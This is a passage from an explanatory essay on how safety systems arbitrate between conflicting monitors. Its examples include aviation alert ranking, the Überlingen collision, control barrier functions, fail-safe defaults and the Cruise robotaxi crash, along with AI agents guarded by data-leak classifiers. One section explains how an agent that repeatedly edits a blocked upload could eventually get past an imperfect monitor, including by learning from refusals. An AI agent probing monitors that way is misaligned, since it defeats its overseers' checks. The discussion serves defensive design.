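The script is better than stopping the agent, because overspending by $10 matters less than losing 50,000 records. It is also better than the upload. If the script is unavailable, the rulebook does not rank stopping the agent against the upload. The arbiter must still select one, so the designer would need to add a tie-break or have a person decide. A complete ranking would hide this problem by always producing an answer, even if nobody had thought about that pair.

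### Can anyone rank the consequences in advance?

Skoog emphasises that EVAA does not fix the weights given to different consequences. A regulator or other authority can supply the rules of behaviour, which can vary by place. Aviation Week's Graham Warwick suggests that a drone flying from open country into the airspace over Tulsa could load the city's rules on privacy and noise.

AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a similar idea for automated cars. It uses value hierarchies that include aims such as punctuality and saving energy. Each hierarchy applies within a stated context, which includes the type of road, the weather and the passenger. The car hands control to the passenger if necessary.

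Rules that depend on context can fit the situation better, but the designer has more to check. If a drone loads new rules during an avoidance manoeuvre, the hazard with the highest consequence might change, and control could pass to another monitor halfway through a turn. The drone could prevent this by keeping the old rules until the manoeuvre ends.

A more basic difficulty is that hazards of the same type often differ widely in the harm they could do. A "data leak" might expose medical records or invented test data. A drone crash might destroy only the drone if it happens in a field, but could kill a child if it happens in a playground. A ranking by type gives both leaks the same priority, and does the same for both crashes. To distinguish them, the monitor has to estimate the possible harm in each case, as the loss-of-control monitor in NASA's drone trials did when it counted the people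 below.

### A likely loss against an unlikely disaster

A hazard ranking can also give too much weight to an unlikely danger. Suppose a drone detects a light aircraft carrying two people. If the drone continues, it has a one in 100,000 chance of hitting the aircraft. If it turns away, it has a 90% chance of hitting a radio mast, which would destroy the $50,000 drone but injure nobody. Assume that the harm from a mid-air collision is $20 million.

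| Choice | Chance of harm | Harm if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | $200 |
| Turn away | 90% | $50,000 | $45,000 |

A ranking of life above property makes the drone turn away, although the expected harm is 225 times as high. The two rules agree only if the chance of a collision is more than

$45,000 / $20,000,000 = 0.00225

or about one in 440.

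This objection is weaker if the monitors trigger late. The F-16's ground-collision system, for example, takes control only when a crash is imminent. If a traffic monitor raised an alert only when the chance of collision was at least 10%, the expected harm from continuing would be $2 million or more, and turning away would clearly be right. The trigger threshold in such a system already screens out unlikely hazards, so the arbiter can rank by severity alone.

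Monitors for AI agents often cannot be that selective. In the voting example, only 0.5% of a single data-leak classifier's alerts were real. Suppose a leak would cost the company $2 million. Suppose also that the backup script is unavailable, so blocking the upload has a 90% chance of losing data that would cost $100,000 to rebuild. If only one classifier raises an alert, the expected cost is $10,000 for letting the upload continue and $90,000 for blocking it. Comparing expected harm would therefore let the upload continue, although ranking by severity would block it.

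Better evidence could reverse that result. With two-of-three voting, 8% of alerts were real, so the expected harm per alert is $160,000 and blocking is the better choice. Voting and hazard ranking therefore work best together, with the arbiter first estimating how likely each hazard is and then comparing what the hazards could cost.

Relying on expected harm alone still has problems. Nobody can measure a one-in-100,000 chance from a few hundred test flights, and a company could justify almost any choice by adjusting the probabilities. Many people also object to setting a price on a death. A fixed priority order is easier to inspect and harder to manipulate. For automated vehicles, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) describe the risk of possible accidents with predefined parameters and combine it with the moral claims of the people affected, using several possible decision rules suited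 to different situations.

A simple compromise is to rank hazards by severity but ignore any below a minimum probability. With a minimum of one in 1,000, the drone in the first example would continue past the light aircraft, but turn away if the chance of collision were 10%. The designer would have to publish and defend only one number, the minimum. The main weakness of this method is that it would treat hazards just above and just below the minimum very differently.

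### Cockpit alerts and the time left to respond

Airliner cockpits rank alerts mainly by urgency. FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), a US regulation in force since January 2011, defines three levels:

- A warning requires the crew's immediate awareness and an immediate response.
- A caution requires immediate awareness and a later response.
- An advisory requires awareness and may require a later response.

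A hazard that could destroy the aircraft an hour from now can rank below a lesser one that needs attention immediately. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which explains how manufacturers can comply with its alerting rules, puts time-critical warnings first, such as those about windshear (a sudden change in the wind that can force an aircraft down) or hitting the ground. Other warnings come next, followed by cautions and then advisories. An alert's level may also rise during particular phases of flight.

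The crew should normally hear one alert at a time. A more urgent alert must interrupt a less urgent one if waiting would delay the crew's response, and the interrupted alert may sound again afterwards if its condition still holds. Manufacturers should document tests or analyses showing that delaying or inhibiting alerts does not reduce safety.

FAA's *AC 25-23* (2000) recommends a detailed order for aircraft with a terrain warning system. EASA's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.070 Failure mode* (2013), from the European regulator, has a similar table and adds a level for each alert. These are selected entries:

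| Alert | Place in FAA's order | Place in EASA's order | Level in EASA's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windshear around the aircraft | 1 | 1 | Warning |
| Descending too fast, "pull up" | 2 | 2 | Warning |
| Closing on terrain too fast, "pull up" | 3 | 3 | Warning |
| Terrain ahead, "pull up" | 4 | 7 | Warning |
| Windshear ahead | 5 | 8 | Warning |
| "Minimums" (the height for deciding whether to land) | 6 | 10 | Advisory |
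| Terrain ahead, caution | 7 | 11 | Caution |
| Bank angle | 18 | 22 | Caution |
| TCAS command to climb or descend | 20 | Not numbered | Warning |
| TCAS notice of nearby traffic | 21 | Not numbered | Caution |

The detailed order does not strictly follow the three levels. EASA ranks the "minimums" callout, an advisory, above a terrain caution. It also ranks the V1 callout above the engine failure warning. V1 is the speed above which a crew should no longer abandon the take-off, so this ranking is sensible because a crew whose engine fails near V1 needs to know whether it can still stop. A short callout can be worth hearing first even when the other alert signals a worse hazard.

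The two rankings also put terrain and traffic in opposite orders. For an unpiloted drone, EVAA ranks a collision with another aircraft above one with the ground, because only the first is likely to kill anyone. On an airliner either could kill everyone on board, and the FAA puts terrain first, plausibly because the other aircraft can also move out of the way. A software company that copied either order without checking the reasons for it could easily choose the wrong one.

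### Dealing with hazards in turn

Ranking by urgency works when there is time to deal with every hazard. Suppose an agent can do only one task at a time. At 11:40 p.m., it has to complete an eight-minute database copy before midnight and a two-minute payment by 11:45 to avoid a $5,000 penalty. If it starts with the copy because missing that deadline would be worse, it finishes at 11:48 and misses the payment deadline. It can meet both deadlines by starting with the more urgent payment, which it finishes by 11:42, and then completing the copy by 11:50.

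In general, write cⱼ for the time that response j takes and dₖ for the time left before hazard k does its harm. An order prevents every hazard if

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≤ dₖ for every k

If any order meets this condition, handling the hazards in order of deadline also meets it, provided that all the responses can start now and none affects another.

The answer changes if the copy takes 19 minutes. If the agent made the payment first, the copy wouldn't finish until 12:01 a.m., and the company would lose the database to save $5,000. The agent should start the copy and accept the penalty. A reasonable rule is to handle tasks in order of deadline when there is time for all of them, and to use the harm ranking to decide which to drop when there isn't.

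A designer needs fairly good estimates of both times to apply this rule. A pilot can often finish a terrain escape manoeuvre in less than a minute, but an agent that starts to repair a server may not know whether the work will take five minutes or five hours. Some responses also rule out later ones. For example, a drone that lands immediately because its satellite positioning has failed cannot then fly away from the crowd below.

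### The Überlingen collision

A ranking is dangerous if people or machines follow different versions of it. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with a crew of two were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing courses near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two stations, noticed the conflict late.

The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the aircraft's TCAS units commanded the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and the controller, who did not know about the TCAS commands, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft therefore descended, and they collided 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction, killing all 71 people on board.

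Either source of instructions would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. TCAS issued coordinated commands for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The controller planned for the Tupolev to descend while the 757 stayed level. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the 757 crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

The Tupolev's flight manual described following the controller as the most important way to avoid a collision and TCAS as an additional aid, so the crew was not simply disobeying when it followed the controller. German investigators later found that the international and national rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

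The same conflict had already occurred over Japan on 31 January 2001. A controller told one Japan Airlines jet to descend when its TCAS commanded a climb. The crew followed the controller, while another jet descended on its own TCAS command. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, but the evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

### The rule after Überlingen

On 30 August 2002, eight weeks after Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) wrote to its member states. In *ACAS Provisions and Operational Procedures* (2002), it told them to stress that pilots must follow a TCAS command and never manoeuvre in the opposite direction, even if a controller instructs them to. (ACAS is ICAO's general name for systems such as TCAS.) In *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), ICAO traces its work on clearer rules to the investigation of the Japanese incident.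 The warning therefore existed before Überlingen, but the rule changed only after the collision.

The text that ICAO set out requires pilots to respond immediately to a TCAS command unless doing so would "jeopardize the safety of the aeroplane". It adds that stall, windshear and ground proximity alerts have precedence. UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.OP.205 Airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS)* likewise puts ground proximity and windshear warnings above traffic advisories. The resulting order is

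stall, windshear and terrain > TCAS command > controller's instruction

This order does not rank the first three against each other. A pilot who gets terrain and stall warnings together has to climb without stalling the aircraft. An arbiter then needs a manoeuvre that stays within both limits, which a simple ranking does not provide.

The controller ranks last, despite usually seeing more traffic than TCAS does, because TCAS is a last resort. According to guidance distributed by the FAA (2022), in normal operation TCAS triggers only if both the controller and ground warning systems have failed. By then, the controller's picture of the traffic has often proved incomplete, and there may be no time to correct it by radio.

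Engineers also changed TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014) lists the system's failure to reverse a command as a contributory factor in both the Japanese and the German accidents. Under version 7.0, TCAS could keep commanding one aircraft to descend while the other was also descending. According to an FAA booklet, version 7.1 improves the logic for reversing a command when two aircraft chase each other vertically. To keep flying in European Community airspace, existing aircraft had to have the new version by 1 December 2015, more than 13 years after Überlingen.

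### Whether pilots follow the commands

Pilots may not carry out the top-ranked response even when the ranking is clear. Monitoring of TCAS in Europe after 2000 found many cases in which pilots responded wrongly to the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". *TCAS II version 7.1*, a separate account of the upgrade that followed, explains that these pilots increased their rate of climb or descent when they should have reduced it. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with the more specific instruction "Level off, level off".

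These cases come from recorded and reported events, which probably include more mistakes than ordinary encounters do. They show that wrong responses happened repeatedly but do not give a compliance rate.

Even a measured compliance rate would count all failures to comply equally, though some do more harm than others. Suppose 95% of crews follow a command, 4% do nothing and 1% manoeuvre in the opposite direction, independently of one another. Both crews would then comply in about 90% of encounters between two aircraft with TCAS. In most of the remaining encounters, one crew would do nothing, and the other aircraft's manoeuvre might still be enough. In about 2% of all encounters, at least one crew would do the opposite of its command, as at Überlingen, and could cancel the benefit of the other's manoeuvre.

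According to guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond to a command "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". That makes the pilot's duty clear, but the other aircraft must still avoid a collision whatever the crew does. The improved reversal logic helps because it can change the other aircraft's command when the first aircraft does something unexpected.

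Software can avoid much of this problem if the arbiter controls the switch, as it does in EVAA. The problem returns when a monitor's output is only advisory. For example, when Claude Code's input probe adds a warning, the agent still has to interpret it and act on it. Agents that share a task also need the same order of priority. If two agents are about to change a customer's record, one might follow an instruction from the database to wait while the other follows one from an administrator, and neither would make the change.

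## Choosing one response that satisfies several monitors

When two hazards both need immediate action, as when a pilot gets terrain and stall warnings together, an arbiter can look for one response that deals with both instead of ranking them.

Hobbs and colleagues compare the two approaches using the example of an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and cross a geofence, the boundary of the airspace where it may fly. A modular system such as EVAA has separate monitors and deals with the most critical hazard first, so the aircraft may avoid the ground by flying through the geofence. An integrated system considers both limits before it chooses a manoeuvre.

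These invented figures are for a drone flying towards a hillside near a fence. They give the smallest margin the drone would have during each manoeuvre.

| Manoeuvre | Height above the ground | Distance inside the fence | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb straight ahead | 40 m | −60 m | No, crosses the fence |
| Climb and turn right | 25 m | −10 m | No, crosses the fence |
| Climb and turn left | 15 m | 20 m | Yes |
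| Turn left without climbing | −10 m | 50 m | No, hits the hillside |

A ground monitor acting alone would probably choose the straight climb, which gives the most height. By the time the geofence monitor took control, the drone might already be outside the geofence. An integrated system would choose the climbing left turn.

That choice gives up 25 metres of height. If the terrain map showed the hillside 20 metres too low, the drone would hit it in the left turn but clear it in the straight climb. A manoeuvre that satisfies every monitor often has a smaller margin against the worst hazard, so the designer has to set minimum margins that allow for errors in the data.

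The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS) combines protection against collisions with the ground and with other aircraft. If an aircraft near the ground is on a collision course with another, the system considers only escape manoeuvres that also clear the terrain. This works only if there are several manoeuvres to choose from. The separate system for mid-air collisions has nine, while the F-16's ground-collision system has one.

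Hobbs and colleagues say integration greatly increases cost and development time, but give no figures. Engineers can verify and upgrade the parts of a modular system separately. In an integrated system, changing the geofence could alter how the aircraft avoids the ground, so engineers would have to check both functions again. The extra work is easier to justify if the geofence surrounds a stadium than if it marks the edge of an empty test range.

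The design of an integrated system also has to account for harm from the response itself. The developers of the F-16's system ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. For example, the system must not start a recovery during aerial refuelling. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

### Adding up costs or taking the worst

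According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the technology, TCAS first finds the best command for each nearby aircraft as if that aircraft were the only threat. If all the commands are in the same direction, TCAS issues the strongest. If some are to climb and others to descend, it uses a set of hand-written rules to choose.

ACAS X, a newer family of systems, compares the costs of every action instead. Write Cᵢ(a) for the expected cost of action a if aircraft i were the only threat. ACAS X chooses the action with the smallest value of

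C(a) = max(C₁(a), C₂(a), …, Cₙ(a))

An alternative is to add the costs:

C(a) = C₁(a) + C₂(a) + … + Cₙ(a)

The methods can all give different answers, as in this invented case with two other aircraft, A and B:

| Action | Cost from A | Cost from B | Sum | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on course | 60 | 70 | 130 | 70 |
| Climb | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Descend | 0 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Turn left | 30 | 35 | 65 | 35 |

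The best action against A alone is to descend, and the best against B alone is to climb. An arbiter that must follow one of those two commands cannot select the left turn, because it is not the best action against either one alone. An arbiter that minimizes the worse of the two costs selects the left turn, and one that minimizes their sum selects the climb.

If the costs measure only expected harm, their sum is the total expected harm, and the climb is better on average. Judging each action by its worst cost instead avoids leaving a high risk from any one aircraft. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as a risk-averse strategy and cites earlier work that found it safer than adding the costs.

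One possible reason is that the costs also include a penalty for disturbing the pilot. Adding the costs counts that penalty once for each aircraft, although the pilot hears only one alert, so the system may wait too long. In simulations during the development of ACAS X, however, the two methods had nearly the same collision risk, and both did better than TCAS.

Taking the worst cost can also lead to inaction. In an example from the review, two aircraft are equally close on opposite sides. Turning either way could be equally bad, so the system selects no manoeuvre. If the aircraft on the left is farther away, the system selects a left turn.

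ACAS X calculates the costs separately for each aircraft because a joint calculation quickly becomes too large. If five quantities describe an encounter with one aircraft, and each can take 20 values, there are 3.2 million combinations. With two aircraft, there are about 10 trillion.

A weakness of the shortcut is that each cost is calculated as if the pilot will later be free to respond to that aircraft alone. *Decomposition methods for optimized collision avoidance with multiple threats* (2011), an early paper on the approach, warns that a manoeuvre that resolves one conflict may cause another. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes an automated search for likely failures of ACAS X in simulation. The search found rare encounters among several aircraft that went wrong because the aircraft coordinate only in pairs. The developers of ACAS X already knew about this problem, and it is unclear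 whether any manoeuvre would have worked in those cases.

The risks from several aircraft are easy to combine because they are all risks of collision. An arbiter for the database example would first have to express leaked records, lost records and overspending in the same unit, which is difficult.

### Control barrier functions

A controller that can adjust its speed or steering continuously does not need a list of manoeuvres. It can calculate the smallest change that keeps the system within every limit. Engineers often do this with control barrier functions, which Luo, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming*, apply to robots that work in contact with people. The method uses these quantities:

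- x is the state of the system, such as its position.
- u is the control, such as its speed, and u₀ is the control that the untrusted component requests.
- h(x) is the safety margin. The state is safe if h(x) is zero or more.
- γ is a positive number that limits how fast the margin may shrink.

If ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes, the control must satisfy

ḣ + γh ≥ 0

The smaller the margin, the more slowly it is allowed to shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. Each monitor adds one such condition. The controller then solves a quadratic program to find the u that minimises (u − u₀)² while meeting every condition.

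Take a cart on a rail whose speed the controller sets directly. Somebody is working at the 10-metre mark, so the cart must not pass it. Another cart is following, and the gap between the two must stay at least 2 metres. If x is the position of the first cart, y the position of the follower and v the follower's speed, the margins are

h₁ = 10 − x

h₂ = x − y − 2

With γ at 0.5 per second, the two conditions become

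u ≤ 0.5(10 − x)

u ≥ v − 0.5(x − y − 2)

Suppose the first cart is at 8 metres and the follower is at 5 metres, moving at 1.2 metres per second. The controller can then choose any speed from 0.7 to 1.0 metres per second. If the navigation software requests 3 metres per second, the quadratic program reduces the speed to 1.0. A request for 0.9 would pass unchanged.

Now suppose the follower is moving at 2.5 metres per second. No speed satisfies both monitors, because the first cart must go no faster than 1.0 metres per second to protect the worker but at least 2.0 to keep its distance from the follower.

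### When no control meets every limit

The usual remedy is slack, an amount δ by which the program may relax a condition. Since the worker matters more than the carts, a designer would keep the worker's condition strict and relax the other:

minimise (u − 3)² + pδ², with u ≤ 1, u ≥ 2 − δ and δ ≥ 0

Here p is the penalty for using slack. For any positive p, the solution is u = 1 and δ = 1. The cart stays slow enough to protect the worker, while the follower closes in at 1.5 metres per second. The 1-metre margin between the carts will disappear in about 0.7 seconds unless the follower brakes. Slack guarantees that the program has a solution, but that solution may be unsafe, as *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out.

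A designer could instead relax both conditions and put a larger penalty on violating the worker's. With penalties of 100 for the worker's condition and 10 for the follower's, the program chooses a speed of about 1.11, which exceeds the worker's limit of 1.0. Raising the worker's penalty brings the speed closer to 1.0, but no finite penalty makes it reach 1.0 exactly.

Luo and colleagues object that such weights cannot enforce a strict priority. Their method solves a series of quadratic programs, one for each priority level. Strict limits define which controls are allowed. Each program finds the allowed controls that come closest to meeting its level's goal, without undoing the results of the levels above.

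In Luo and colleagues' main example, a person guides a robot arm by a handle. Joint limits and collision avoidance are strict constraints. The remaining goals, in order of priority, are to preserve how the arm feels at the handle, limit its kinetic energy, and keep the rest of the arm following its normal controller. The feel at the handle, a performance goal, therefore ranks above the energy limit, a safety goal. The researchers argue that the exact energy limit is uncertain and a brief excess may be tolerable, whereas a collision may do immediate damage. This order would be a poor choice for a robot that could injure a patient by briefly exceeding the energy limit.

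The programs can be difficult to solve fast enough. *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (2025) notes that leading solvers become inefficient when they prioritise inequalities, the form safety limits usually take. Its proposed method resolved conflicts in real time in one control application.

The size of the penalty matters even when only one condition has slack. *Proactive Hierarchical Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Prioritization in Close Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2025) strictly enforces a robot's minimum distance from a person's head but lets the robot relax its minimum distance from the hand. If the penalty is too small, the robot may move closer to the hand than that minimum to carry out its task.

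In the cart example, suppose the follower is again travelling at 1.2 metres per second, so 0.7 would be a safe speed for the first cart, but the navigation software sends the first cart a stop command. With slack on the follower's condition, the program gives a speed of 0.35 when the penalty is 1 and 0.69 when it is 100. Both speeds are too low to meet the follower's condition, even though 0.7 would meet both conditions.

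A designer can avoid this by allowing slack only when the program has no solution without it. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) does this for uncrewed boats, which wind and currents can push too close together. It relaxes only the conditions that cause the failure and penalizes their slack heavily, so that the boats move apart quickly.

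The cart example assumes that speed can change instantly. But for vehicles with limited braking, *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution* (2026) concludes that raising the penalty cannot eliminate slack. The designer has to start with a larger safety margin instead, which leaves the vehicles less room to work.

### Making the limits compatible in advance

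Sometimes a designer can rule out the conflict altogether. The two conditions on the cart have a common solution only if the lowest speed that the follower allows is no higher than the highest speed that the worker allows:

v − 0.5(x − y − 2) ≤ 0.5(10 − x)

This simplifies to

v ≤ 0.5(8 − y)

When the follower is at 5 metres, its speed must be no more than 1.5 metres per second. This condition no longer depends on the first cart's position, so the designer can prevent the conflict by limiting only the follower's speed.

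*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) studies this kind of conflict, in which several safety conditions set different bounds on the same control. When the physical limits of motors and brakes are included, a control that satisfies every condition may exist in only some of the system's states. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that such a control always exists for one class of constraints. Proving safety also requires showing that the control is regular enough for the conditions to keep holding over time.

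Another approach is to choose limits that one known action always satisfies. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) describes a controller that assists a human operator. Two of its three limits concern the operator's workload, and the third restricts how far the assistance can change the system's behaviour. Giving no assistance satisfies all three, so the program always has a solution.

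Refusing a request usually has the same role in access control, but an airborne drone has no equivalent.

### Editing an agent's action

An arbiter cannot calculate the nearest safe action for an AI agent as it can for a cart's speed, because the agent's possible actions are not ordered on a numerical scale. It can still test alternatives against all the monitors. In the database example, the backup script should satisfy all of them.

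The arbiter could also ask the agent to edit the upload. Removing the customers' names might satisfy the data-leak classifier but would leave the company with an incomplete copy. Compressing the file might bring the cost under the spending limit but prevent the classifier from reading it. Every monitor therefore has to check the edited upload, including those that raised no alert before.

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed architecture for controlling AI agents, repeats its checks from the beginning if a person changes an action instead of approving or refusing it, and only then runs the action. An automatic editor would also need a limit on the number of rounds of edits and checks, because each fix could trigger another alert.

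Repeated attempts have a more serious problem when the monitors are imperfect. Suppose a data-leak classifier misses 5% of leaks and the agent proposes ten versions of an upload, all of which would leak data. If the classifier's errors were independent, the chance that it would pass at least one version would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

If the monitor always gave the same verdict on all ten attempts, the chance would remain 5%. The true figure probably lies between the two, and it could be higher if the agent learns from each refusal how to avoid the next. This can happen even if the agent intends no harm. An arbiter could reduce the risk by counting attempts and asking a person after two or three similar ones fail. Exact rules, such as a list of approved destinations, do not have this weakness.

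### Should a language model settle the conflict?

A company could also give all the alerts to one language model and let it choose the response. The model might identify that the upload caused both the spending alert and the leak alert, and that the backup script avoids both. A fixed ranking would account for that connection only if somebody had written it in.

Besanson rejects this design when it means that a language model silently decides which constraint to break. SARC requires the company either to settle such conflicts in advance, in the system's specification, or to pass them to a person. The specification divides constraints into hard ones, which no action may violate, soft ones, which an action may violate at a stated cost, and ones that require a person's decision. They combine as follows:

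- An action may go ahead only if no agent's hard constraint blocks it. If that leaves no way forward, the system asks a person.
- When soft constraints overlap, the system uses the highest cost instead of the sum, so that two agents applying the same regulation do not count it twice.
- When several constraints call for a person's decision, regulatory ones come before contractual ones, and contractual ones before operational ones.

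The main argument for this rule is that an auditor can check it. For each constraint, the specification states where the system must check it and how it must respond. An ordinary program can then compare the record of an agent's actions with the specification, without access to the language model. If a model instead generated a compromise between two alerts, there would be no declared response to compare it with. The model might produce a convincing explanation for its choice, but it could choose differently the next time. For the same reason, Besanson is suspicious of any check that requires another call to a language model. Such calls also slow the agent down.

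The obvious reply is that no specification foresees every combination. With n monitors, the number of ways in which two or more can raise alerts together is

2ⁿ − n − 1

The four monitors in the database example can raise alerts together in 11 different combinations, but the 25 policies in Pathak and Jain's system have more than 33 million. Nobody will have considered most of these. The system can ask a person what to do when a combination has no planned response, but this works only if the person answers in time.

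Some requirements are also too vague for an exact rule, such as Baracaldo's example of preventing a chatbot from flattering its users. No deterministic method can enforce this, so a less reliable one is the best available. Baracaldo dismisses prompts as "Pretty Please policy enforcement" when an exact rule is possible.

Letting a single reviewing model read all the evidence behind the alerts also removes the protection of keeping sources separate. Giving it only the alerts and a few fixed facts about the action would reduce its exposure to misleading text like that in Zanolini's tests.

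The evidence does not settle the disagreement. Besanson tested SARC in a simulation where an agent placed 1,000 purchase orders per run. With SARC, no order above €50,000 went through without approval, compared with about 27 per run with a system that checked orders only afterwards. Two simpler systems also blocked all of these orders. None of the five systems in the test used a language model to resolve conflicts, and the test did not measure how well SARC resolves them.

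Settling conflicts in advance cannot correct a monitor that misses the hazard, so SARC still depends on accurate checks. In the simulation, when the checks missed 10% of violations and enforcement failed 5% of the time, about 3.7 unapproved large orders went through per run.

The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Besanson allows the agent's planning model to consider the constraints when it proposes actions, provided that enforcement does not depend on the model. A language model could therefore search for an action that satisfies every monitor, while an ordinary program checks the result and records the actions it rejects. In the database example, the model could suggest the backup script but could not decide that a leak was acceptable to save the data. If the spare disk were full, there might be no acceptable action. The company would then need a declared priority between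 leaking the data and losing it, or somebody available to decide at 11:40 p.m.

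## Stopping or carrying on: fail-safe and fail-operational defaults

If the spare disk in the database example is full and nobody answers at 11:40 p.m., something will still happen. The agent will upload the data, wait or shut down. A system's default is what it does when nothing has selected a response. An arbiter needs one in at least four situations:

- Two alerts call for incompatible responses, and no rule ranks them.
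- A monitor crashes or cannot read its input, so its silence tells the arbiter nothing.
- The arbiter has not decided by the time the system has to act.
- Every response on the arbiter's list is unavailable, like the backup script when the disk is full.

Programmers often set a default without noticing. Suppose a program calls a classifier and gets no reply. The code that handles the error might log it and carry on, or it might cancel the action. Either choice sets a default, though the programmer may have been thinking only about preventing a crash.

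### Five terms for defaults

| Term | What the system does after a fault or in doubt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Goes to a state that its designers take to be harmless | A railway signal turns red when it loses power |
| Fail-operational | Keeps performing its function | A second fly-by-wire computer takes over from a broken one, and the pilot can still steer |
| Fail-degraded | Keeps performing its function at a reduced level | A Boeing 777 changes to its simpler secondary controller |
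| Fail-closed | Blocks whatever it cannot check | A content filter crashes, and the chatbot sends no answers |
| Fail-open | Lets through whatever it cannot check | The same filter crashes, and the chatbot sends unfiltered answers |

The last two terms describe a gate, and either setting can be the safe one. An electric door lock that releases in a power cut lets people escape from a fire, but it also lets thieves in.

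Engineers also call a component fail-silent if it produces no output after a failure. *Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a US patent, treats this as equivalent to fail-safe only "in appropriate cases". A silent brake controller, for example, is safe only if something else can apply the brakes.

A fail-operational system may need to keep running for only a limited time after a failure. Schorn (2021), in a thesis on automated driving, explains that some systems must keep working after a single failure until a human driver takes over or the vehicle reaches a safe state. The fail-operational part of such a car is there so that the car can still make a fail-safe stop.

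### Three premises behind stopping

Stopping is a common default, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. There is a state in which the system does no harm.
2. The system can reach that state from where it is now.
3. The state stays harmless for as long as necessary.

Hobbs and colleagues give an exact version of the third premise. Write x(t) for the state of the system at time t, and let S be a set of states that respect every safety limit. S is a safe set if

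x(t₀) ∈ S ⟹ x(t) ∈ S for every t ≥ t₀

so a system that is in S stays there. Whether a set has this property depends on the controller. A car 50 metres from a wall may be in the safe set while its brakes work and outside it once they fail. The fault that calls for a default can therefore also remove the ability to stop.

A stop usually has to remain harmless only until somebody takes over. If it remains harmless for a time h and somebody takes over after a time r, the third premise requires h ≥ r.

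| System | Does a harmless state exist? | Can the system reach it? | Does it stay harmless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in flight | Yes, parked on the ground | Only by flying on, perhaps for hours | Yes |
| Car in traffic | Usually, stopped out of the way | Often within seconds, but braking can cause a crash | Depends on where the car stands |
| Half-finished software change | Usually, with the change complete or undone | Only if the agent can finish or undo it | Yes, but a half-finished state may not |

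An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational because the aircraft can take a long time to reach a safe state, which means landing. Even after an F-16 automatically recovers from a dive, it is still flying and needs working controls.

Cars have the advantage that they can quickly reach a safe place such as an emergency lane, as TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4*, a supplier's guide to automated driving, points out. The manoeuvre can still do harm, as the US road safety regulator found when it investigated the robotaxis of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary.

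For Cruise's cars, braking hard seems to have been more dangerous than standing still. According to NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume* (2024), none of the reviewed cases of a car stuck in the road led to a crash or an injury, though the risk depends heavily on where the car is. Cruise's software braked hard 7,632 times, and its cars contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured vulnerable road users. The 7,632 events include justified braking, so they do not give an error rate.

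Crash figures leave out some of the harm a stationary car can cause. Cruise's robotaxis had repeatedly got in the way of emergency responders, and a fire engine stuck behind one would not appear in NHTSA's crash count.

The second premise is often false for software changes. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders from an old table to a new one when a monitor stops it halfway. New orders go into the new table, but the shipping program still reads the old one, so some customers' parcels are never sent. The shop could use either table if it held all the orders, but the damage grows every hour that they are split between the two.

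A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. If the agent stops partway through, the database restores the earlier state. A transaction cannot undo a sent e-mail or a payment, so a designer should put such steps last.

Nuclear reactors show how much the third premise can require. A fail-safe trip ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps giving off heat, so the cooling must be fail-operational. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors tripped as designed after the earthquake. The tsunami then cut off the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

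In the database example, stopping the agent at 11:40 p.m. satisfies the first two premises, because the data is intact on the old server, but it fails the third at midnight.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

A system can also do harm by leaving an acceptable stopped state for one its designers consider better. On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both.

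| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Its software wrongly identifies a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect and see the car pulling over |
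| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds puts the car in a degraded state, which makes it stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

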